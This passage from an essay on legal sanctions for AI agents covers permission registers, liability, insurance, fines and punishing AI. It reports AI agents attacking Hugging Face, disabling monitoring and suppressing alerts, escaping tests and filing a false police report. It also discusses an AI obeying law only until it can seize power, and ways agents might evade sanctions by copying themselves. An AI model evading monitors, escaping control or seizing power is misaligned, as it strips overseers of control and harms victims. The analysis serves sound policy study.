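Arbel and colleagues count legal permissions as assets, since an agent that can't lawfully run a factory or enter a market can't pursue goals that depend on doing so. Their register could record what each agent may do, such as commit its company to obligations of up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A transaction outside those limits would fail, as a card payment does when it exceeds the cardholder's limit.

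In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for taking such permissions away. They start from the idea that people learn from law by acting, suffering a consequence, remembering it and behaving differently next time. When an AI agent acts, the consequence falls on somebody else, and they note that punishing that person has "no demonstrated effect" on what the agent does next.

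Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would register each agent to a legal person and attach machine-readable contracts and policies to it. Software they call a legal interlock would check every important act against these documents, then allow it, block it or refer it to someone else. If a bank's payments agent tried to pay out more than its limit, the payment would not go through.

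After a confirmed breach, other parties' systems would narrow what the agent may do in proportion to the breach, and restore its permissions once it had put things right. Blycha and colleagues take the idea partly from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti, a hunting people of the Ituri forest in central Africa. A hunter named Cephu put his net in front of everyone else's to catch the game first. The others took back the meat and refused to speak to him for several hours, and a youth denied him a chair. That night Cephu joined the singing, and the matter was over. (Other anthropologists have criticised Turnbull for idealising the BaMbuti.)

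Graduated penalties have an advantage over a ban, because an agent that faces total exclusion for a small breach has nothing more to lose by committing a large one. Salib and Goldstein see the same problem with threatening an AI that already expects shutdown. If the purchasing agent loses a quarter of its spending limit for a small breach and can earn it back, it still has three quarters to protect and a reason to cooperate.

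The design also blocks some ways of evading a sanction. The interlock would stop a registered agent from copying itself unless the copy was also registered, with no wider powers than its creator. Cancelling the creator's authority would cancel that of every agent below it. The registrar would refuse to register new agents for a person whose agents had already lost their registration, so renaming an agent would not get it registered again. But Blycha and colleagues accept that the system could not stop somebody copying openly available weights onto a private computer, and they rely on registered companies refusing to deal with the copy.

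They have designed the architecture but not tested it, and they have a commercial interest in it, since they invite governments and companies to discuss building it. They call whether an agent changes its conduct after losing permissions "an open empirical question" and propose using the records to measure it. The controls are meant to work even if the agent's conduct doesn't change, by incapacitating it, so any deterrent effect would be a bonus.

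### Registers that exist or are on the way

Digital identity checks already work on a huge scale. Web browsers verify the certificates of the sites they connect to billions of times a day, and office software such as Slack gives each user different permissions that an administrator can withdraw. Arbel and colleagues cite these systems as proof that a register of A-corps is practical. They are good evidence that computers can check who holds a key, but they don't show that losing a key would deter an AI agent.

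Some governments have begun to consider registers for AI agents. CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 the Singaporean MP Tin Pei Ling called for such an infrastructure, arguing that agents act on people's behalf and must be identifiable and accountable. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports the government's reply that it was working on safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners. Blycha and colleagues cite a newspaper report that Singapore is considering adapting the internet's domain name system, which connects web addresses to computers, to track agents.

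Several companies want to use that system too. *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, in the German newsletter Domain Brief, describes their rival proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Verisign wants new kinds of entry that would let other computers find an agent and check its cryptographic details. Identity Digital proposes a lasting identity, tied to a responsible party, that others could trace even after the domain had changed hands. A project called Groundmark would have each agent sign its requests, without a central register. The IETF held a special session on the subject in July 2026, but had not formed a working group when the newsletter appeared. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* also notes the domain industry's commercial interest in the outcome.

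These proposals mainly provide thin identity. They could help a victim find the company behind an agent, which is valuable. But an operator can buy another domain name cheaply, and a name doesn't show whether two agents share a goal or a budget.

Voluntary registration would also miss the cases that matter most. Arbel and colleagues point out that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials, that a dishonest agent can present false ones, and that some customers would rather not know who they are dealing with. They would eventually require agents to register before doing anything significant in public, and businesses that failed to check would share the liability.

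### Paying AIs to cooperate

Withholding a promised payment can deter as much as a fine. If the purchasing agent gets money for 40 extra orders at the end of the quarter unless someone detects a breach, and the chance of detection is 0.3, an agent that commits a breach again loses money for 12 orders on average. A promised payment can also influence an agent that has no assets yet, or one that expects to be switched off and so can't be threatened with anything worse.

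Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would reward some of their AI workers by letting them use some of the company's resources for their own purposes, because these workers would have no legal identity and could not hold money. A human owner might do the same for an AI manager. An owner and an AI with different goals could both gain from this, as employers and employees do.

But the AI has to believe the promise. Under current law it could not enforce one, and Salib and Goldstein say contracts between people and AIs are unenforceable at best. An owner could take the work, delete the AI and keep the money. Contract and property rights would help only if the AI could bring a claim after its owner switched it off, which would probably require a human or another AI to represent it.

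Payment also works only if the AI has purposes beyond its task. The purchasing agent has no use for computing power outside its task, so it can benefit only from a bigger budget. An AI with purposes of its own may want the money for something harmful, and then the payment helps fund what people were trying to prevent. People could restrict what the AI buys, but each restriction makes the payment less attractive to it.

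### Crime, patience and wealth

Lynn LoPucki, an American legal scholar, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the law should ban algorithms from running businesses. As Arbel and colleagues describe his argument, such businesses would be useful mostly for crime and might move to whichever country regulated them least. They could suit criminals because the police can't arrest an algorithmic manager, and the company's assets could vanish before anyone obtained a court order.

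Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make crime harder, because each would have a known human owner and a record of everything it did. They propose dealing with lax jurisdictions by controlling access to what an AI business needs, such as American customers and computing power. This is a good answer for businesses that want to operate openly. But criminals could still register under a front man's name or not register at all, and Arbel and colleagues note that buyers and sellers of illegal goods prefer secrecy.

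Refusing to create A-corps might not stop algorithms from running companies either. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that American company law already lets an algorithm direct a limited liability company. Wyoming also recognises organisations that run partly on software. If Bayern is right, LoPucki's objection is a reason to change existing law as well as to reject new forms of company.

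A more serious worry is that an AI could obey the law only until it was strong enough not to. Suppose continuing to trade is worth 100 to an AI, while seizing power would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The AI does better by trading as long as its chance of seizing power successfully is below 10%. Doubling the value of trade raises that threshold to 20%. But an AI that keeps growing more capable will eventually pass any fixed threshold, and owning property could help it do so sooner.

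Arbel and colleagues answer that an AI seeking power would look for resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and seize what it holds through an A-corp. They also expect other A-corps to defend the legal order because those companies profit from it. That check would be weak if many of them ran on the same model and shared its goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could reduce this risk by requiring developers to train models in different ways. Even then, fines cannot restrain an AI if courts are unable to enforce them.

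Successful A-corps might also end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation would quite possibly go to a few AI companies instead. A-corps would at least be visible to the tax authorities. Governments could tax them, give the money to people who had lost their jobs, and limit each A-corp's size according to its record of good behaviour.

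These measures would work only while people kept control of the government. Rich companies already lobby against taxes and regulations, and wealthy A-corps would have the same reasons to do so. A legislature could cap A-corps' assets before any of them had much influence, but the cap would also limit the size of any fine a court could collect.

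## Do sanctions on the people and companies behind an AI steer it?

A-corps are only a proposal, so today a court can fine only a person or an ordinary company for an AI agent's conduct. The fine affects the AI's behaviour only if that person or company changes the AI or how it is used. A developer can retrain the model. An operator can rewrite the agent's instructions, limit what it may spend, or stop using it for that job. The agent doesn't have to value anything or know about the penalty, because the fine deters the people who develop or operate it.

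### How a fine on the owner changes the agent

Suppose the purchasing agent places 10,000 orders a year and sends 200 of them to suppliers that haven't passed the safety inspection. The regulator detects one breach in ten and fines the owner €5,000 each time. On average the owner pays

0.1 × 200 × €5,000 = €100,000

a year. Software that blocks payments to uninspected suppliers would cost €30,000 a year and stop 90% of the breaches, saving €90,000 in fines, so the owner buys it. The agent now breaks the rule 20 times a year instead of 200, although its own objective is the same as before. If the fine were only €1,000, the software would save €18,000 and the owner would do without it. (These sums leave out what the owner gains from the cheap supplier, which makes the software less attractive.)

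A clawback is weaker. If the accounting agent makes the false entry without the chief executive's knowledge, she still has to repay the extra $400,000. But she loses only what the entry brought her, so the clawback alone gives her no financial reason to spend time or money supervising the agent. A clawback also doesn't apply to harm that leaves the accounts correct, such as a cyberattack.

A director loses more from disqualification than they gain from a breach, and British courts have disqualified directors for failing to supervise others. In the late 1990s the High Court disqualified directors of Barings, the bank that collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson hid enormous losses. It held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a director who handed the accounts to an AI agent and never checked them.

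### Where the chain breaks

Each of these sanctions depends on the person being able to foresee the danger. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents running on OpenAI's experimental models and lasted two and a half days. California sued OpenAI in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen a flawed environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous. On this view, OpenAI could have contained the models without predicting what they would attack.

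Supervision is a harder problem. If an agent takes a million actions a year, checking each one for a minute would occupy about ten people full time. The owner in the example would not pay ten salaries to avoid €100,000 in fines. Automatic monitoring is cheaper, but it can fail. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's own finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

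The authorities also have to find out about a breach. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If companies can keep most incidents secret, they are unlikely to be sanctioned, however large the fine.

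Sanctions won't reach some of the people responsible. An anonymous user in a country that won't cooperate may run an agent on openly available weights, and the developer can't retrain copies it no longer controls. Others won't have enough money to pay the fines. If the purchasing agent belonged to a company with only €25,000, the fines could bankrupt the company and still cost its owner less than the €30,000 software.

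Some evidence suggests that companies change their systems under pressure. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. These measures limit or monitor what agents can do and don't depend on the agents fearing anything. But OpenAI announced them before California sued, and it also had customers and a reputation to protect, so nobody can say how much the threat of legal sanctions contributed. Wider research on corporate crime found that combinations of measures deterred companies more consistently than punishment alone, which suggests that we shouldn't attribute such changes to fines alone.

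### A company with no human managers

All this is harder if the company has no human managers. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, consider companies run entirely by software. They expect the first to be subsidiaries with one narrow job, such as owning a single robot taxi and handling its bookings and bills. Some places, including the Cayman Islands, already allow companies without human directors.

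Limited liability encourages owners to take excessive risks, because they keep the profits but lose only their investment if the company can't pay its debts. Managers' personal liability is one of the main checks on this. A self-driving corporation has no managers to sue, and courts usually make shareholders pay only when they have abused the corporate form. A business could therefore put its riskiest work into an automated subsidiary with few assets.

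Armour and Eidenmüller also expect the choice of goal to replace managers' self-interest as the main problem of company law, because an algorithm pursues whatever goal somebody gives it. German law gives managers wide discretion by telling them to act in the company's best interests, but a programmer would have to decide how much the share price matters and over what period. Armour and Eidenmüller ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its share price in the short term.

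Armour and Eidenmüller would therefore have the law define a range of permitted objectives. Founders would declare at registration that their company's algorithm stayed within that range, and the authorities would wind up any company that strayed outside it. Armour and Eidenmüller reject a stricter alternative, in which officials would approve only the algorithms they considered socially acceptable, because the uncertainty would discourage worthwhile investment and officials might decide arbitrarily.

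This proposal suits software with an explicit goal that an inspector can read. A language-model agent has no such goal written in its code. Its founders could honestly declare that it aims at lawful profit even though training had given it a tendency to hide losses. Regulators would have to test the agent's behaviour as well as read the declaration.

Even an algorithm with an acceptable goal will sometimes act unlawfully, so Armour and Eidenmüller want the company using it to be strictly liable, meaning that it pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. They think the company can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, because it decides how to specify and deploy the algorithm. Under a negligence rule, many victims would get nothing, and courts would struggle to decide how careful a company should have been.

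A negligence rule also fails to control how much people engage in a risky activity. Suppose an agent earns its owner €500,000 a year but causes an average of €800,000 in harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under negligence, the owner doesn't pay for the harm because nobody was careless, and so keeps using the agent. Under strict liability, the owner pays for it, loses €300,000 a year, and withdraws the agent. Armour and Eidenmüller accept that the same pressure discourages innovation, and leave each country to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

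### Compulsory insurance and shareholder liability

Strict liability doesn't help if the company can't pay. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that raising the minimum capital owners must put in wouldn't solve this, because the company may have lost that capital by the time a victim makes a claim, and a very high minimum would keep out new businesses. They prefer compulsory liability insurance, with the required cover depending on the line of business. A company without human directors would have to prove it was insured before it could register.

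Suppose a self-driving company has assets of €5 million and a 1% chance each year of causing €50 million of harm. It can halve the risk by spending €100,000 a year on safeguards.

| | Expected yearly cost without safeguards | Expected yearly cost with safeguards, before paying for them | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.01 × €5 million = €50,000 | €25,000 | €25,000 |
| Full insurance at a fair price | 0.01 × €50 million = €500,000 | €250,000 | €250,000 |

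Without insurance, the safeguards aren't worth buying, because the company can never lose more than it has. An insurer charges the company every year for the risk of a remote disaster it could otherwise ignore, and the safeguards reduce those premiums by enough to cover their own cost.

Insurance gives a company a reason to be careful only if the premium reflects the company's own precautions. Armour and Eidenmüller expect private insurers to price the risk better than government agencies would, but insurers rely on past claims, and a new AI agent has few. An update to the model could also change the risk suddenly. Thousands of companies may run agents on the same weights, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. If the insurer charged every company the same premium, an insured company would have less reason to be careful than one that paid for its own accidents.

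The alternative is to make shareholders pay the victims in proportion to their holdings. If the company in the example caused €50 million of harm and used up its €5 million, someone with 2% of the shares would owe 2% of the remaining €45 million, or €900,000. Investors would then take an interest in what the company's software did. Armour and Eidenmüller think this at least deserves consideration, although limited liability helps companies raise money for risky projects. Their practical objection is that owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies that own shares in each other, a problem that insurance avoids because nobody has to find the owners.

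In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, proposes passing liability up the chain of ownership until it reaches a company with human investors, a human governing body and enough money to repair the harm. If no such company exists, the individual investors would pay. He would start with strict liability and treat a company's ignorance of how its AI works as "the exact opposite of a defense". Later, the law might excuse companies that could show, with reliable evidence, that their AI was safer than human decisions alone.

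Strine, Armour and Eidenmüller all worry about havens. Countries compete for AI investment, and a small country could earn fees by registering self-driving corporations with secret owners and no insurance. Some legal systems try to prevent this by applying the law of the place where managers run the company, but a company managed by software can put its "management" wherever it is registered. Armour and Eidenmüller call it naive to expect worldwide cooperation, and see a realistic prospect of common rules only in bodies such as the EU, which can bind their members. Strine proposes that courts ignore the haven's protections and pursue the parent company, which works if the parent has assets that the court can seize.

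### The fines now available

Two of the best-known AI laws already threaten companies with fines. The EU's AI Act sets maximum fines that depend on the breach. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Law | Maximum fine for a large company | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities or courts |
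| AI Act, most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% | National authorities or courts |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | European Commission |
| SB 53, as passed | $1 million per violation | A court, if the state attorney general sues |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, which should be enough to concern any board. But Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses that these are maximum fines and that the actual amount depends on the case. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also evaluate their models and restrict access to them. A restriction stops a model from causing harm in the EU through legal sales, regardless of the developer's or the model's goals.

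By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it was preparing its first formal cases, over agents that had escaped from tests, and might open them that month or in January. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, the €600 million can't deter a developer from running tests carelessly.

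The fines in SB 53 are much smaller, and they punish a company for failing to publish its safety plan, follow it or make required reports. A cyberattack by an AI agent isn't in itself a breach. The law gives developers a reason to be open, which may make them more careful, but the fines are only loosely linked to the AI's conduct. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped provisions on liability. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws since passed in New York and Illinois that also centre on transparency and incident reports.

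California's attorney general has meanwhile asked for penalties under an older law against unfair competition, which allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both of the OpenAI entities in the case, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which a large AI company would hardly notice. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company deceived, though, and a million misled users would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and to change its practices under a court order. Surrendering profits has the same weakness as a clawback. The court order could matter more, because it would change how OpenAI tests its agents without relying on the company's own sums.

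OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by a group of campaigning organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. It lists incidents such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police, and asks for court orders, not money. A sanction on the whole industry may be easier for each company to obey, because a developer that pays for better safeguards falls behind if its rivals don't.

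Executives are less exposed than their companies. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and personally named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman and the company put a fast release of ChatGPT ahead of users' safety. The case concerns harm to people who talked to a chatbot, not an agent that broke into a computer system. But it puts the threat on someone who can delay a release, and a company could do the same by adding AI failures to its executives' clawback agreements.

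### Directors who rely on AI

Directors can also face lawsuits brought on behalf of their own company, but under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interests. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that the rule assumes the directors made the decision. If a board simply follows an AI system it doesn't understand, there may be no human judgement for the court to respect.

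They would keep the protection where AI informs the directors' judgement and withdraw it where AI replaces that judgement. They compare this with American cases in which courts criticised boards for relying on financial advisers with conflicts of interest. An AI system can have a similar problem, for example if a director gets a supplier-rating model tuned to favour a firm in which he holds shares. A careful board would find out who built the system and what it optimises, keep records of its own discussions, and have a procedure for strange results.

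Montagnani and Passador say in the paper that they are not arguing for reforming the rule. They went further in a blog post reported by Board Agenda, proposing a "BJR 2.0" that would protect only directors who can demonstrate "informed stewardship". Either version would give directors a personal reason to question the accounting agent before they approve its figures.

Armour and Eidenmüller acknowledge the danger that directors will produce documents instead of exercising judgement. A board could record a ten-minute discussion of the agent every quarter without changing how the agent works. Directors may also face criticism for not using AI once it becomes standard for spotting risks, so they can't escape the problem by avoiding it. The business judgment rule mainly concerns harm to the company. Armour and Eidenmüller would deny its protection to directors whose poor oversight of AI harms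 outsiders, which would make the threat relevant to people such as the customers of an unsafe supplier.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out sanctions on the AI itself by refusing to treat it as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and natural features. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers and make owners or users responsible for the harm their systems cause.

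Such laws stop a company from escaping liability by blaming its software. They would also prevent those states from letting an AI own property that could be taken from it. But they don't make anyone supervise an agent better, and a ban on personhood alone doesn't settle who pays when the human owner was careful. It also doesn't necessarily stop software from directing a company, since the company is already a legal person and the software needs no rights of its own. Ohio's ban on AI holding company office addresses that more directly, but only for companies under Ohio law.

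### Is human liability enough?

People who think these sanctions are enough can point out that every AI agent has a developer who trained it and usually an operator who gave it a task and permissions. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face only because people had built a test environment with a way out. Even when nobody could have predicted a particular act, strict liability gives the company a reason to reduce the risk, and a company that can't reduce it can stop using the agent. On this view, a company can still be made to pay for the harm in Nerantzi and Sartor's cases, where no human is criminally responsible because criminal law requires a guilty mind.

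The other side can reply that withdrawing the agent is a crude response. The owner whose agent earns €500,000 and causes €800,000 of harm gives up all its useful work because he can't tell its good decisions from its bad ones in advance. The agent may have the information to tell them apart when it acts, as the murderous employee does in Arbel and colleagues' example. If a penalty could influence the agent's decision directly, the owner could keep the useful work and prevent the breaches. Several companies may also share control, with one training the model, another supplying its tools and a third setting the task, and each may expect the others to take precautions.

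That argument depends on the agent responding to the penalty, and most agents in the experiments so far didn't respond reliably. Owners can often get the same benefit by other means, such as the payment block in the purchasing example, which stops 90% of the breaches without blocking lawful orders. When several companies are involved, a court can make each of them liable for the full amount and let them divide it in their contracts. The case for human liability is therefore good when the company is solvent, within reach of the courts and able to change the system.

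Sanctions are much weaker when someone runs an agent anonymously, or when a self-driving subsidiary has no money. Compulsory insurance could solve the problem for many of the subsidiaries, but not for people who never register. Giving the agent its own assets wouldn't help much with those people either, since someone who hides from the courts can also hide the agent's money.

Neither approach works against very large harms. If an agent could cause €100 billion of damage and the company behind it is worth €10 billion, the company has no financial reason to consider the other €90 billion, and few insurers would cover it. An agent with its own deposit would have even less to lose. To prevent harm on that scale, the authorities would have to stop the agent before it acts.

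## If a sanction does not deter an AI, what else can it do?

### Taking away the power to act

Incapacitation works even if the threat of it does not deter the AI. A bank can cancel an agent's payment permissions, a regulator can suspend a product, and a court can bar an AI system from preparing accounts. In the simulated town, software blocked every attempted crime.

Swiss police have already taken a real program into custody. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, describe Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. In 2015 the police learned that its purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and seized the program along with the goods. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The seizure can't have deterred the program, but it prevented further purchases while the police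 held it.

If an owner can start another copy, a ban achieves little. Authorities may do better to control something the agent needs but can't duplicate, such as a bank account or a supplier's ordering system. A thousand copies of a purchasing agent can't pay anyone if the bank rejects them all. Some systems have no such weak point. Abbott and Sarch warn that an AI running on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, might be particularly hard to deactivate.

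Incapacitation also stops useful work. Suspending the purchasing agent for a year would stop its 9,800 lawful orders along with the 200 unlawful ones. The payment block is less disruptive but lets a few breaches through, so a suspension makes more sense if a single breach could kill someone.

Destroying an AI system harms its owner and customers, even if they did nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch call this "spillover" and point out that prison also harms a prisoner's children. They see it as a reason to choose narrower remedies, such as reprogramming.

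### Paying the victims

Switching off an AI doesn't pay the hospital bill of someone it injured. Most AIs own nothing, so the money has to come from people. If nobody was careless, or nobody can find the operator, there may be no one to sue.

Abbott and Sarch suggest a fund financed by a tax on the owners, developers or users of AI. Their model is the US vaccine injury programme, which taxes each vaccine and compensates people who suffer rare side effects, regardless of who was at fault. If a country charged €5 a year for each of a million registered agents, the fund could pay ten victims a year €500,000 each, including people harmed by unregistered agents.

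A flat charge gives owners no reason to be careful, because the owner of a dangerous agent pays the same €5 as everyone else. The fund could charge more for agents with bad records, or recover its money from a careless owner when it finds one. Even a flat charge would fund compensation for victims, which a fine paid to the state would not.

### Warning everyone else

Public naming can change what people do about an AI, even if the AI has no interest in its reputation and never learns that it was named. If a regulator reports that an accounting agent made false entries, companies can stop using it, auditors can check its past work, and other regulators can look for the same fault.

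Copying makes bans easy to evade, but it also makes this kind of information more useful. If the fault lies in a model's weights, a finding about one instance is a warning about every agent that runs on them, whereas a finding that one director falsified accounts is little evidence about other directors. The report would have to identify the exact version of the model and the instructions and tools it was using, because the fault might lie in the instructions or tools instead.

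A bare list of breaches could mislead buyers. Suppose one system has 40 recorded breaches in a million tasks and another has 10 in 10,000. The first has more breaches, but the second breaks the rules 25 times as often. A useful register would therefore publish rates, and regulators would need companies to report how many tasks their agents do.

### Convicting a machine

A court that convicts an AI treats it as something that can do wrong, which is much harder to justify than suspending it. Abbott and Sarch concentrate on "Hard AI Crime", cases in which no human is guilty, which Nerantzi and Sartor later took up. In one of their examples, a program buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns to order radioactive material from students' online discussions of engineering projects, and students die. The programmers and the university had taken reasonable care.

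Abbott and Sarch accept that existing AI would probably not respond to criminal punishment, but argue that punishing it could still deter people. Destroying a profitable system costs its developers, owners and users money, so they would have a reason to avoid systems that might do serious harm. This is a crude sanction on the owner, since the system's value may be unrelated to the harm. A fine could match the harm more closely.

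Condemnation is the more distinctive benefit. By convicting an AI, a court officially tells victims that what happened to them was wrong, which may make them feel more secure. People also tend to blame machines that seem human, and might lose respect for a criminal law that ignored this. But Abbott and Sarch worry that courts would be giving in to mob justice, because a popular punishment can still be unjust. A conviction might also suggest that an AI is the equal of a human, which could encourage people to trust it too much or demand rights for it.

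The obvious objection is that most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm or knowledge that it will follow. Abbott and Sarch offer three replies:

- **Borrow a human's state of mind.** Courts already attribute an employee's intentions to a company, and could attribute a developer's or user's to an AI. This is little help with Hard AI Crime, where there may be no guilty human to borrow from.
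- **Do without one.** A legislature could create offences for AIs that require no guilty mind. Such offences are usually unfair because they condemn the blameless, but Abbott and Sarch think this matters less for an AI that has no feelings or well-being. Criminal law also requires a voluntary act, so they suggest giving AIs a legal duty to avoid certain harms and treating any failure as the offence.
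- **Define one by behaviour.** In the criminal law theory that Abbott and Sarch adopt, people are culpable when their conduct shows too little regard for interests the law protects. An AI that can take those interests into account, but acts as if they hardly mattered, could meet the same test.

Abbott and Sarch draw their account of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people who intend a result adjust what they are doing to bring it about. Suppose accounting software rejects an AI agent's attempt to book next year's sales early. If the agent tries another account, and then a false date, it is adjusting its actions to reach the inflated figure, and a court could say that it intended to inflate the accounts. An agent that had merely misread an invoice would have no reason to keep looking for a way around the rejection. Abbott and Sarch expected such cases to need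 difficult and expensive expert evidence, though a complete log of an agent's actions would now supply some of it.

An AI could conceivably be convicted on this basis, but its sentence might not count as punishment. H. L. A. Hart's definition requires punishment to involve pain or something else "normally considered unpleasant". Abbott and Sarch reply that a prisoner who wants to be in prison is still being punished. They also suggest that a court could convict an AI without punishing it and still express most of the condemnation.

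Abbott and Sarch conclude that AI should not be punished. They find the idea coherent in theory, but the law would first have to make AIs legal persons. Even if AIs had only duties at first, they might later gain rights, as American companies did. Abbott and Sarch would rather make a human or company the "Responsible Person" for each AI. For a commercial product this would normally be the manufacturer or supplier, and otherwise the owner, then the developer, then the user. Failing to supervise the AI properly could be a crime, and convicting the Responsible Person would express much of the same condemnation as punishing the AI.

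They added in 2019 that there had been no high-profile cases of Hard AI Crime. The incidents of 2026 are more serious than anything they had to consider, but they don't clearly change their conclusion. California says that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. If the courts agree, they can hold the company responsible without convicting its AI agents.

### What the public wants

Many people want to punish AI programs and robots that cause harm. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents online and repeated the study with 244 people chosen to represent the population. Each participant read about a supervised or fully autonomous agent (an AI program, a robot or a human) that caused harm in medicine or war. Participants then rated, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very), how responsible the agent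 was, how much it should be punished and how aware it was of what it had done.

| Average rating in the main study | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Lima and colleagues summarise this as a desire to punish agents that people think have no mental state. The awareness rating is low but not zero, so some participants evidently thought the machines had a little awareness. Others did not want to punish the machines at all.

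People who read about a machine also rated what they thought punishment would achieve, on a five-point scale where zero was neutral. They didn't think it would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75) or give it what it deserved (−0.89). They were mildly confident that the machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55), but this doesn't explain why they wanted to punish it, because those who believed it wanted no more punishment than those who didn't. They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), although a court could take nothing from a machine that had none.

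The study measured what people said about a short story, not whether punishing an AI would satisfy a real victim. It also predates ChatGPT, and people who use AI every day may judge an AI differently. *Till I can get my satisfaction* does cite some evidence from behaviour, a 2004 experiment in which a computer program split money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it.

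### Revenge for the victim's sake

Even if people don't expect a machine to care about being punished, punishing it may benefit them. Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, imagines a driver who hits a pedestrian and perhaps never thinks about it again, while a charity immediately pays all the pedestrian's costs. Mulligan expects the victim to feel that something is still missing, and calls it satisfaction, meaning the restoration of the victim's standing after a wrong.

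Mulligan argues that victims of robots can't choose to get this satisfaction from whichever person the law finds convenient. In her example, one gardening robot out of many learns from unusual experiences to break windows instead of pruning bushes. Nobody could have predicted this, and the robot's programmers can't explain it. Mulligan thinks it is most accurate to say that the robot caused the damage, so being angry with it is as reasonable as being angry with a dog that bites. She would let courts order that the robot be reprogrammed or taken from its owner. The most satisfying remedy might be an early medieval one, "noxal surrender", in which the victim's family received the animal or object that had done the harm and could use it or destroy it.

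The psychology Mulligan cites only partly supports her proposal. In one study, punishing wrongdoers kept people thinking about them for longer. In another, revenge was satisfying when the offender understood what it was for. A robot may be unable to show that understanding in a way people would recognise, so Mulligan proposes that an official or the public acknowledge the wrong instead. But that acknowledgement may provide most of the benefit without any revenge. Mulligan herself notes that some people sue mainly for a finding in their favour, as the singer Taylor Swift did when she won a symbolic $1 from a man who had groped her.

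Software is also harder to hand over to a victim than a gardening robot. The victim could smash a disk holding a model's weights while thousands of instances kept running elsewhere. Deleting every copy would deprive the developer of its product, but it might still not feel like revenge to the victim.

### Letting people off

Punishing an AI system may satisfy people so much that they stop asking who built it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* cites several works that raise the concern that blame could shift from developers to AI, and that companies could encourage this by making their systems seem more human. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for wrong information from its chatbot, but a 2024 ruling held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answers, just as it was for the rest of its website.

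Whether blaming an AI reduces the blame on people is still an open question. Participants in Lima and colleagues' study also wanted to punish the people and companies behind the machines. In an earlier report on the same survey, *Will Punishing Robots Become Imperative in the Future?* (2020), the team insisted that any punishment of machines should be in addition to human liability. That would protect victims' legal claims, but a company could still use the well-publicised deletion of an AI to draw attention away from its own decisions.

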